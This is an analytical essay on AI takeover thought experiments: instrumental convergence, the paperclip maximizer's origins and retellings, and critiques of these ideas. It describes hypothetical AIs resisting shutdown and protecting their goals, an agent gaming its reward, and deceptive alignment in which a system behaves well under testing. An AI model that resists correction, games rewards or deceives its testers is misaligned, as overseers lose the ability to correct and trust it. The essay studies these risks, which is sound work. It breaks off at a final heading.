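# AI takeover stories meant as illustrations, read as predictions and mocked

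## The claims that the stories were meant to explain

AI takeover scenarios are stories of how AI systems could gain power that humans cannot take back. Researchers and philosophers who worry about advanced AI have told such stories since at least the early 2000s. A few have become famous, including one about a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips and another about microscopic robots that kill everyone at once. Film-makers told their own versions long before, and *The Terminator* (1984) still comes up in public discussion.

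People who told AI takeover stories as warnings usually wanted to illustrate a general claim and chose the details for convenience. Their listeners have often remembered only the details. Some repeat the stories as predictions, critics attack and sometimes mock those predictions, and the storytellers reply that they never made any. Judging this dispute requires knowing the claims, which are fewer and less vivid than the stories.

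### Superintelligence and misalignment

A superintelligence is an AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one. *The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes economic, scientific and military ability in its definition. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence with present methods.

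Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Definitions vary a little, and the philosopher Thorstad (2026) collects several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, some about a system's goals and some about its behaviour. The degree of misalignment matters more than the exact definition. On Thorstad's reading, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would already count as misaligned, but nobody would worry about it.

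Small alignment failures are easy to find. In an outer alignment failure, the makers specify the wrong goal and the system pursues it. For example, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In an inner alignment failure, the makers train for one goal and the system acquires another. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad, who reports both cases, objects that they involve very simple systems and come nowhere near a catastrophe. This objection is fair, because the cases show that the mechanism exists but not how far it scales.

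### Two theses about goals

Most of the stories lean on two theses, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave both of them the names that stuck.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible agent. A brilliant machine could have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating digits of pi forever. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. It does not imply wisdom, and a good deal of later argument comes from readers who assume that it does.

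The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, not which goals engineers are likely to produce. The philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for some task is presumably more likely to end up wanting to do that task than to want something picked at random from all conceivable goals. Anyone who cites orthogonality as a reason to expect disaster therefore also needs to show that harmful goals are likely.

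Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to stay running, gather resources and avoid interference. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro first made the case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He called these tendencies "drives" and wrote that sufficiently advanced AI systems would have them "unless explicitly counteracted". The paper's recurring example is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play while it is switched off, so by its own scoring almost anything is better than being off. More computing power would improve its game, so it has a reason to get more. It would play less if someone changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

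In the conference talk, which Omohundro published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot also breaks into other machines to copy itself and behaves "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls that his nine-year-old nephew followed the argument easily, and that some adults at his lectures stood up, red in the face, and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. He also allows for exceptions in the post, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off.

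Bostrom kept the idea and dropped the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns for instrumental reasons, and nobody has a drive to do so. The 2012 paper lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals:

- self-preservation
- keeping one's present goals
- better reasoning
- better technology
- more resources

From their usefulness Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. Critics have since gone to work on that inference.

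### Four outcomes and an off switch

A small example shows why an agent can have a reason to stay on even if survival is not one of its goals. Suppose it can reach any of three outcomes, A, B and C, if it stays on, but only outcome D if someone switches it off. Nobody knows what the agent values, so each outcome gets a random value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties. Each outcome then has a one in four chance of being the best, so there is a three in four chance that the agent can get its best outcome only by staying on.

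Counting gives the same result. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes. In 18 of them the 4 goes to A, B or C, and in 6 it goes to D. With 99 outcomes that involve staying on and a single off state, the highest value goes to one of the 99 in 99 of every 100 assignments.

The three-in-four figure depends on the set-up, though. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and having to fend off its operators takes 0.25 off the value of any outcome the agent reaches by staying on, then staying on is the better choice in only about half of the cases. If a designer can make D the most valuable outcome, the agent will accept being switched off every time. The figure reflects an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals and was not measured on any machine.

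Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general version of this claim for agents that always choose optimally in environments with finitely many states. Roughly, if one choice leaves open a copy of every option that another does, plus others, most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first choice. Shutdown is a dead end, so most of them favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues add that this does not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, because the policies that real systems learn are rarely optimal and designers try to choose good rewards.

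Thorstad thinks the gap is wider than that caveat suggests. The claim that an agent will pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would be useful to it, and the claim that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

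Thorstad also objects to counting states. Designers could replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but, say, count sheep. If D in the example above is split into three kinds of sheep-counting, the odds of avoiding it drop to even. If it is split into a hundred, about 97 per cent of randomly chosen agents will count sheep. Perhaps this gives designers an easy fix. Or perhaps a sensible agent would see that all the sheep states amount to the same thing, in which case the number of states was never much of a guide to what it would do. The objection seriously weakens arguments that start from random goals. It is less of a problem for Omohundro's example of the chess robot, which stays on in order to play chess, however many harmless alternatives there are.

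Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are random, and finds that its choices would be biased in three ways: towards leaving less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards allowing more choices later. The off-switch example relies on the third bias, which Gallow warns against reading as a desire to survive. If such an agent had to choose between a safe exit that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette after which, if it lived, it could choose again, this bias would favour Russian roulette.

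One outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who has to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Gallow finds "grains of truth" in instrumental convergence but thinks they don't by themselves support the view that catastrophe is the default. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly concludes that the claim has at least an element of truth but may turn out to have limited use for prediction.

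The thesis gives engineers a good reason to check whether a system resists shutdown or hoards resources, but it doesn't establish how likely either behavior is.

### Why a machine would do harm, and how it could win

The full argument for worrying about takeover has more parts than these two theses. Thorstad sets it out in a version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who holds that by 2070:

1. it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act on goals;
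2. people will have strong incentives to build them;
3. aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
4. some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans;
5. this will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power;
6. that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Nearly all the famous stories serve one of two purposes in this chain. Some explain why a machine without malice might harm people. The chess robot is one of these, and the paperclip maximizer is the best known. An older example, which Turner and colleagues credit to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, has a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. The goals in these stories are deliberately silly, so that readers can't attribute the harm to hatred or ambition and have to look for another cause.

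Other stories are about what a far more capable opponent could do, and in these the opponent's weapons matter far more than its goal. Bostrom writes that molecular nanotechnology (proposed machines that would build objects, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule) would be useful for an extremely wide range of goals, and it appeared in takeover stories for a long time afterward.

MIRI expects such a lopsided contest partly because of what happened in the board game Go. Within a year, programs went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days without seeing any human games. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. This is good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit. But Go has fixed rules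 and a board that both players can see, and a program can win without obtaining a laboratory, money or anyone's cooperation. The stories about weapons try to explain how an AI could get these things, and they receive most of the ridicule.

The stories' two purposes, showing why an AI might resist human control and how it could succeed, are best kept separate, because an objection to one often doesn't affect the other. A chemist who shows that some nanomachine could not work has not shown that a chess robot would lack a reason to resist being switched off. But if a philosopher shows that the robot would have no such reason, the motive is gone, and whether the nanomachine could work hardly matters.

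### Illustration, forecast and literal reading

An illustration is a story told to make a general claim understandable, without asserting that events will go that way. A forecast is a statement that certain events will happen, or will happen with a stated probability. A literal reading treats an illustration as a forecast, or as a report of something that happened.

Suppose a fire brigade prints a leaflet about a man who leaves a pan of hot oil on the stove to answer the door, gets talking to a neighbour, and loses his kitchen to a fire. The story illustrates the claim that unattended hot oil catches fire. If the brigade's chief says that the town will have forty kitchen fires next year, that is a forecast, which anyone can check a year later. A householder who dismisses the leaflet because "I never answer the door when I'm cooking", or who asks which street the man lived in, has read the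 story literally and hasn't addressed the claim about unattended oil.

Bostrom made much the same distinction for AI in 2012. He argued that we can predict that a superintelligence would pursue the convergent goals, but "not the specific actions" it would take to reach them, because it might well find plans that no human has thought of. On that view, the specifics of any detailed takeover story are almost certainly wrong, and whoever tells the story should say so upfront.

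Both critics and proponents have blurred the line between claims about existing AI and claims about more advanced systems. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, a project at Utrecht University, takes Omohundro's paper to be about "AIs of the kind we already have", as if chess programs then on sale might threaten anyone who got in their way. The paper's abstract is about "sufficiently advanced" systems. Still, it is somewhat understandable to read the argument as a prediction, because Omohundro had told the Memphis audience that it covered all the systems under discussion at that conference, once they became powerful enough, and had said flatly that a carelessly designed chess robot "will resist being turned off".

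Some of the people who tell these stories also make real forecasts. MIRI writes that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". That forecast doesn't commit MIRI to any particular account of how extinction would happen. When the same people then describe one way it could happen, listeners understandably lose track of which statements are forecasts.

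The main stories and disputes, by date:

- **1984:** *The Terminator*, a film in which a military computer network turns on humanity.
- **1986:** grey goo, Eric Drexler's runaway self-copying machines; Eliezer Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria" followed in 2022.
- **2003:** the paperclip maximizer, in an essay by Bostrom.
- **2017:** *Slaughterbots*, a short film about small armed drones.
- **2019:** Paul Christiano's account of losing control by degrees; a 2025 paper gave "gradual disempowerment" its name.
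- **2023:** a US Air Force colonel's tale of a drone that killed its operator, which no drone had done.
- **2025:** *AI 2027*, a dated scenario, and Sable, the fictional AI in a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.
- **September 2026:** the demand that people who warn of extinction say exactly how AI would kill everyone.

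## The paperclip maximizer: what it first meant and what it came to mean

The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the popular version of the story, somebody orders paperclips and the machine obeys too well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and wrote the earliest known text that mentions such a machine, says this version gets the lesson wrong. The texts partly support him, but they also show that the popular version comes from reputable sources.

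### The texts of 2003

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky was arguing about hostile AI on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. He wrote that he would find such machines less disturbing if there were more to them than "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that the goal looks stupid to us only because we judge it with a full set of human moral equipment. He did not mention a factory or an order, or explain how a machine would come to have such a goal.

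That summer, at a conference in Baden-Baden, Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which mentions paperclips twice. He first mentions them while arguing that artificial minds need not share human motives. A superintelligence might want only to serve humanity, with no wish to be free, or it might want only to make paperclips and "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis nine years later.

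In the second passage, which is about risk, a "well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In Bostrom's next, subtler example, a superintelligence could bring about a world that looks desirable to us now but has lost something essential to human flourishing. He warns readers to be careful what they wish for.

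Retellings rarely include two other parts of the paper. Bostrom worried mainly about the machine's top goal, which would determine whether it cared what people meant. He thought careless wording was a lesser problem, since people could ask a well-designed superintelligence to work out what they meant. He also recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology.

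It is still unclear who thought of the paperclips first. Yudkowsky's message came more than four months before the conference, but Bostrom must have written the paper some time before he presented it. In it he cites two of Yudkowsky's works but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky remembers writing an even earlier and fuller message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but no such message has turned up. Editors at LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky founded, have changed the credit in LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*. They credited Bostrom, later attributed the idea to conversations between the two men, and now credit Yudkowsky.

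### The factory

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) added the factory and brought the example to a much wider public. In the book, an AI that manages production in a factory receives the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips.

An obvious remedy, asking for a fixed number of paperclips, would not necessarily limit what the machine does. Bostrom considers an AI that has to make exactly one million. After making and counting them, it might still have miscounted, and a careful reasoner never puts the chance of error at exactly zero. If the machine has no other goal, any effort that makes the count slightly more certain is worthwhile, whatever the harm to everyone else, so it keeps building better instruments for checking. The argument depends on a machine that puts no value on stopping,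 which is a design choice and perhaps an avoidable one.

In the book, people give the machine its goal and the machine pursues it. Readers who learned the factory version there learned it from one of the two people who could claim to have invented the example.

### Two ways to end up with paperclips

Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer* gives a technical definition in which the machine scores the future by adding up how many seconds each paperclip lasts. Ten paperclips that last a year each count as much as one that lasts ten years. The machine picks whichever of two actions it expects to yield the higher total. Like the chess robot, it would protect its goal and gather resources.

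The two readings differ on where the goal came from, which the definition leaves out. They correspond to outer and inner alignment failure, terms that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019, long after the first paperclip texts.

| Step | Factory reading (outer alignment failure) | Training reading (inner alignment failure) |
|---|---|---|
| What the makers want | A useful supply of paperclips | Something else, such as a helpful assistant |
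| What they specify | "As many paperclips as possible" | A fair description of what they want |
| What the system comes to pursue | What they specified | Something that went along with success in training and has no value to people |
| What happens once it is powerful | It turns everything into paperclips | It turns everything into that worthless thing, here paperclips |
| What might have prevented it | A better specification | A way to control or check which goal the training produces |

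The agent that gathered keys instead of opening chests shows how the second kind of failure can go unnoticed. While keys were scarce, an agent that valued keys behaved much like one that valued open chests, so the reward could not distinguish between them. In the training reading of the paperclip story, paperclips play the role of the keys, and by the time anyone notices, the machine is too powerful to correct.

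*The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates both failures with the same two characters. In the outer failure, John asks an AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. She empties his bank account, trades Bitcoin, opens factories, and eventually turns the Eiffel Tower into paperclips. John might have avoided this by asking more carefully. In the other version, some quirk of her training has left Mary liking paperclips, so she makes mountains of them whatever John asks for, whether it's ten paperclips or a million dollars and a holiday in Bali.

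The post's writer underestimates outer failure in thinking that inner failure is what makes AI safety so hard, and that without it something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would be enough. A law against harming people has to define harm, and getting that definition wrong is an outer failure. The tomato-watering agent with the bucket on its head was pursuing the reward its makers had written, not a hidden goal of its own.

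Neither 2003 text fits neatly into one column of the table. In his message, Yudkowsky doesn't explain where the goal comes from. Bostrom's "mistake in designing its goal system" could describe either failure, but he also recommends building a superintelligence with an explicit, clearly identified top goal. The programmers of such a machine would write the goal themselves, so the outer reading is more natural.

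### The complaint and the new name

On 27 October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter that people had come to misunderstand the paperclip example. When another user replied with the familiar version, he answered that this was "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and that the lesson people drew from it was "false and not valuable".

In the misunderstood version, as he describes it, the first powerful AI appears in a paperclip factory rather than in a laboratory trying to build one. It carries out orders mechanically, so people get what they had in mind, but far too much of it. He had meant that if people hand the future to just any superintelligence, they may find the state of the world that best satisfies its goal nearly worthless, even if they are broad-minded about what has value.

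This intended meaning concerns where a badly chosen or badly learned goal would lead, however the machine got that goal, so it also differs slightly from the training reading. Yudkowsky had come closer to the training reading in 2018, when he described a goal that looks "randomly-rolled" from a human point of view. That goal isn't about office paperclips, but happens to be most efficiently satisfied by tiny molecular structures resembling them.

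By April 2023 the forum's editors had renamed their entry. In *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon explain that many people thought the story was about an AI told to make paperclips, but that Yudkowsky has since said he intended a lesson about inner alignment. An earlier version of this note presented inner alignment as the original lesson without attributing the claim to Yudkowsky. Adding the attribution was sensible, because the surviving 2003 message doesn't settle what the original lesson was.

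Other users objected that if this was a misunderstanding, people had been teaching it for years. They pointed to Bostrom's book, to the popular introduction to AI risk on the blog *Wait But Why*, and to Robert Miles's videos about a machine that collects stamps, which drew on a post by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. One asked why someone who believed he was trying to save the world, and who had a popular blog, would let a false reading of his best-known metaphor spread for a decade before correcting it. Another compared the two 2003 passages and thought Bostrom seemed to be the originator, but allowed that Bostrom might have misread an earlier version of Yudkowsky's.

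Some of Yudkowsky's early phrasing also left room for the popular reading. In *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, a mailing-list exchange from 2004, his opponent suggests that a paperclip machine would start thinking about what paperclips are for. It might then switch to plastic, branch out into report covers, and finally give up on paper and make magnetic media. Yudkowsky asks why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He adds that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process". A reader could easily take this as advice about choosing the right goal.

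Still, some readers took away the lesson about alien values. On his blog in 2012, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson decided against calling a paperclip maximizer a psychopath, because a psychopath departs from a human norm and the only norm that ever applied to this machine was "the paperclip norm".

Yudkowsky is probably right about what he meant. But Bostrom used the same object to make a separate argument, and its lesson has some value because designers do specify the wrong thing and systems do exploit the error. The popular story is weaker in its picture of who makes the mistake, and that picture changed as the story spread.

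### The retellings

Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) introduced the example to people who had never read about AI risk. The player is the AI and starts with a button that makes one paperclip. Sales pay for wire and machinery. The player also earns the trust of the humans in charge, partly by curing cancer and achieving world peace, and uses that trust to get more processors and memory. After the player releases a fleet of hypnotic drones, humans no longer appear in the game, and the player turns the rest of the Earth and eventually the universe into paperclips.

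The game doesn't depend on a badly worded order. Players gather money, computing power and trust because these make a number on the screen go up, and they learn about instrumental convergence by doing it. Journalists writing about the game reintroduced the order. An article on Techyes (2017) opened by asking what would happen "if we asked a super-intelligent AI to make paperclips". It explained that an AI with common sense might ask how many, while one without it might never stop. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips reveals why AI could be* quoted Bostrom's passage about the Earth and space, then told readers that they were simulating the extinction of humanity and wished them fun.

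In December of the same year, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang used this kind of story to criticize the people who tell it. He began with Elon Musk's version, in which an AI assigned to pick strawberries destroys civilization to make room for strawberry fields. Chiang answered that companies seeking growth at any cost already pursue one goal and ignore the damage. He suspected that technology executives imagine superintelligence as resembling their own companies. Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, later also used the paperclip story to depict capitalism.

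The comparison works well as an account of outer failure. Profit is a rough measure of how useful a company is to its customers, and a company that pursues it hard enough can do harm that few of its own staff would choose. The comparison is less helpful on takeover, because a company consists of people who can refuse, resign or testify, and a government can shut it down. Bostrom had ruled out corporations as superintelligences in 2003 because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect and do many things worse than one person. A suspicion about where executives got their fear also doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. The same reply applies to Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), an essay introduced with the claim that such thought experiments reveal less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears.

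Explainers from 2026 mostly use the story to illustrate outer failure. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026) tells readers that nobody is going to build a machine whose literal goal is paperclips, but still uses the story to illustrate an incomplete goal pursued too well. The headline of IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026) describes an AI "designed to make paperclips", and the Wikipedia article *Instrumental convergence* describes one "tasked with" making them. The story also reached the news agencies in September, when ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity* (2026) included paper clip factories alongside an unstoppable disease and nuclear war.

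Over these retellings the blame has moved from the engineers to the customer. In the 2003 version, programmers make a mistake in designing a goal system. In the 2014 version, a factory's AI is given a bad final goal, and by 2017 "we" are asking for paperclips. Live Science introduced *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (2026), a book excerpt by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, as being about a poorly thought-out prompt. But a prompt is a request to a system that already has whatever tendencies its training gave it. This version is easy to dismiss, because anyone can ask a chatbot for as many paperclips as possible and see that no disaster follows. That test doesn't rule out the kind of mistake Bostrom attributed to programmers, who could still reward the wrong thing in training, and it can't detect an inner failure that shows only once a system has more power.

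Other details of the story changed too. After a prankster sent thousands of paperclips to OpenAI's offices, in one retelling the machine melted people down for the iron in their blood. An adult's body contains roughly four grams of iron, so all humanity would yield about as much metal as the world's steelworks now produce in nine minutes. Multicore and colleagues give a better reason to worry, which is that the machine would use up resources people need to live.

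The computer scientist Venkat Arun challenges Yudkowsky's intended meaning in his retelling, *Let's make paperclips!*, which starts with the usual single objective but questions whether the resulting world would be as empty as everyone assumes. Making paperclips on a cosmic scale would take mining, space travel, science and extensive coordination, and perhaps play and art to keep the thinking fresh. If no central authority enforced the goal, machines that put slightly more resources into copying themselves and slightly less into paperclips would spread, until paperclip-making was a leftover habit. Arun notes that evolution had an equally barren objective and produced friendship and music.

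Arun grants that all this would be catastrophic for humans. But if he is right, a worthless goal could still lead to a world of some value, which Yudkowsky argued was very unlikely. The evolutionary part of Arun's argument works only if the machine stops pursuing its original goal, and a superintelligence as protective of its goal as Bostrom's would try hard to prevent that. The other part works only if art and play are useful for making paperclips, and such a capable planner might well do without them.

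### Why paperclips stuck

According to the forum's editors, the story uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer and because paperclips arouse no strong feelings, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. This keeps readers from arguing about whether the goal justifies the harm. But people order paperclips from factories, so a listener who wonders why a machine would have this goal can easily assume that somebody told it to make them. The March 2003 message did not include that explanation.

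That backstory also has a familiar plot, in which someone makes a foolish wish and gets it, as King Midas did. The training reading is harder to tell as a story because nobody in it makes a mistake that listeners can imagine making, and listeners need to know something about how engineers train AI systems to follow it. This is probably the main reason the factory version became better known, though its early appearance in a bestselling book also helped.

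The new name has changed very little. Multicore and colleagues still describe an AI that improves itself to make more paperclips, and the outlets that told the story in 2026 kept the paperclips. Some users on the forum objected that the editors had merged a teaching story for beginners with a separate theory about what a misaligned superintelligence would eventually do. One said they had never seen an argument that molecular squiggles were a more likely outcome than paperclips.

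Squiggles sound more like a prediction than paperclips, which were too silly for most people to mistake for one. Yudkowsky has explained that if every object of some kind scores a point, a maximizer will make the objects as small as the scoring allows, but that their size isn't important. Giant mechanical clocks would illustrate the same point, provided they were worthless. Asked how likely the squiggles were, he said he had never considered the question and guessed that perhaps one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on them, though he thought this figure could be badly off.

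Another writer on the forum blamed the repeated use of one example more than its name. If people had used a different example each time, the writer argued, a listener who misread one would have found that the misreading didn't fit the next, and would have been left with only the point the examples shared. Yudkowsky had described another possible example in 2008, an AI that is meant to increase human happiness, measures it by counting smiles, and covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

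## The objection that an intelligent machine would never do something so stupid

Critics usually mock the paperclip story by arguing that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the best-known version in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Popular Science adapted its article *We're told to fear robots* from the book.

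Pinker calls the paperclip story and others like it "self-refuting" because they need people and machines to be brilliant and foolish at once. People would have to be gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI, yet "moronic" enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The AI would have to know how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so engineers could not build a superintelligence without it. He writes that robots respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in television comedies like *Get Smart*. He repeated the argument almost word for word in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*.

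### Knowing what people meant and caring about it

People who defend the paperclip story usually reply that the machine would understand perfectly well but not care. A comment on *Alignment is not that hard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says, "The issue is whether it cares."

People, too, can understand what someone wants without caring about it. A con artist has to know what the victim wants, and uses that knowledge to rob them. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a drug addict who pulls off a complex burglary to spend the next week getting high. The addict understands that the householder doesn't want to be burgled, but does it anyway.

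Suppose a paperclip machine works out that its makers wanted a few boxes of paperclips and would be horrified by anything more. Knowing this helps it predict when they will try to stop it. But it still chooses whichever action leads to the most paperclips, and the knowledge alone gives it no reason to choose differently. Multicore and colleagues concede that this may look "more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence", but answer that the machine would protect its goal, as the chess robot would, and so would never correct it.

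Pinker himself supplies the main premise of this reply. Earlier in the same piece, while arguing that a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone, he writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." This is very close to the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, a clever machine also need not want what its makers want. Pinker might answer that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals, but a machine that wants only paperclips has no conflicting goals to balance.

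The objection therefore works against the popular version of the story, in which a customer asks for paperclips and the machine takes the words too literally. It is much weaker against the factory reading if the goal is a reward that engineers wrote, because the system doesn't have to interpret a reward as it would a request. A much cleverer version of the tomato-watering agent might realize that the researchers wanted healthy plants, but its training would still favour the bucket. The objection doesn't apply to the training reading, in which the makers may have described their wishes well but the system ended up with a different goal.

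### Why not just test it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop Pinker's point about testing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They imagine a robot sent to the store to get paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organizations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, so a machine that took instructions too literally would fail long before it controlled a factory.

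This is a good argument against over-literal machines, but it gets weaker as machines understand people better. A system that knows what its testers hope to see can show it to them, even if it would act differently once it had more power. Pinker's two points therefore partly undermine each other, because if a superintelligence is sure to understand our wishes, its good behaviour in a test is poor evidence that it shares them.

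Narayanan and Kapoor call this possibility deceptive alignment and acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They treat it as an engineering problem in which the defenders have several advantages. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and put further safeguards around whatever the system controls. Their position on the paperclip scenario is more modest than Pinker's and easier to defend. They call it a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help settle the question.

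Pinker also expects developers to test and adjust AI as they would any other technology. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. The remark may describe a standard AI developers ought to meet more than one they have met. Pinker had listed Russell among the experts who were not very worried about AI. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), Pinker recounts a critic's objection that Russell does worry about poorly designed AI.

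### The version based on language models

When Pinker wrote his book, a machine that could follow almost any ordinary request was still hypothetical. Language models now do this, which gives his objection a second, better form. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* argues that the most advanced systems seem much more human than early writers on AI risk could have anticipated. They learned from human text, and their behaviour is "quite human, too".

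On this view, training on human language may produce understanding and caring together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument in a January 2026 essay, excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. He writes that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from the first stage of training, when they learn from a large volume of human work. In his account, later training selects among these motivations more than it gives the model a completely new goal. If Amodei is right, training is unlikely to produce a mind that cares only about paperclips, because hardly anyone in the human record has been like that. But a humanlike machine might still be unsafe, because many people in that record have been cruel or hungry for power.

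One defender of the story, commenting on *Alignment is not that hard*, warns that humanlike reasoning doesn't guarantee that a system is pursuing what people infer from its words. A language model may be able to play a nice character who would hand power back after a takeover, but the commenter considers this "barely any evidence" of what a superhuman system would do.

Yudkowsky replies that training on human text could make a machine much more likely to have human values and still leave that outcome unlikely. He compares this to monkeys at typewriters. Monkeys that typed according to the letter patterns of English would be vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys that hit keys at random, but they would still practically never do it.

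The logic is sound, but Yudkowsky's comparison assumes what it needs to show. Monkeys typing with English letter patterns would never write *Hamlet*, but they would get a lot of short words right. The two sides disagree about whether caring about people is more like *Hamlet* or more like a short word. Of the objections here, the one based on language models weakens the training reading most, because it concerns which goals training is likely to produce. It makes an arbitrary goal less likely but does not rule one out.

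### One goal or a hundred

Critics also object that no real system has a single goal. Pinker, quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, says a system that pursued one goal "monomaniacally", oblivious to every other, would be "artificially stupid". He adds that no technologically sophisticated society would invent one and put it in charge.

Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference. He and others gave the machine one goal because the arithmetic is easier to explain. A machine that awarded itself two points for a paperclip, three for a staple and a thousand for a giant mechanical clock would fill the world with whichever earned the most points for the resources used, and people would be no better off. He adds that humans would also look obsessed with a single goal to a creature that cared only about arranging dust in heaps with a prime number of specks,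 because none of the many things humans want has anything to do with dust.

Yudkowsky is right that adding staples to a machine's goals saves nobody, but extra goals could help if one of them might be human welfare. Suppose a machine has a hundred goals, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being about human welfare. The chance that at least one of them is about human welfare is then about one in ten thousand. If each goal has a one-in-a-hundred chance, the overall chance is 63 per cent. Yudkowsky assumes that the chance for each goal is practically zero. This may well be true of goals picked at random, but the argument from language models is that goals learned from human writing are not picked at random.

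One humane goal among a hundred might still not be enough. If every goal yields points in proportion to the resources spent on it, the machine will put everything into whichever goal yields the most points per unit of resources. If instead each goal has the same diminishing returns, the best plan is to split the resources equally, and human welfare gets one per cent. One per cent of a galaxy would be plenty, provided that the machine spent it on actual people rather than a substitute that scored as well but needed fewer resources.

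A goal's limits probably matter more than how many other goals the machine has. *Paperclips broad and narrow scope goals*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a superintelligence sent to fetch a quart of milk. Like Bostrom's machine with its million paperclips, it might fetch the milk and then never stop checking that it had. If the order is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, the machine has either succeeded or failed when the time is up, and has much less reason to go on. By contrast, the goal of a paperclip maximizer, as Yudkowsky defines it, covers the whole lifetime of the universe.

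The single-goal objection therefore defeats neither reading of the story. Asking for limited goals is a better response to the factory reading, because there the makers choose the goal and could include a deadline. In the training reading, they don't control which goal the system acquires, so they can't be sure it has a deadline.

### Asking language models what they would do

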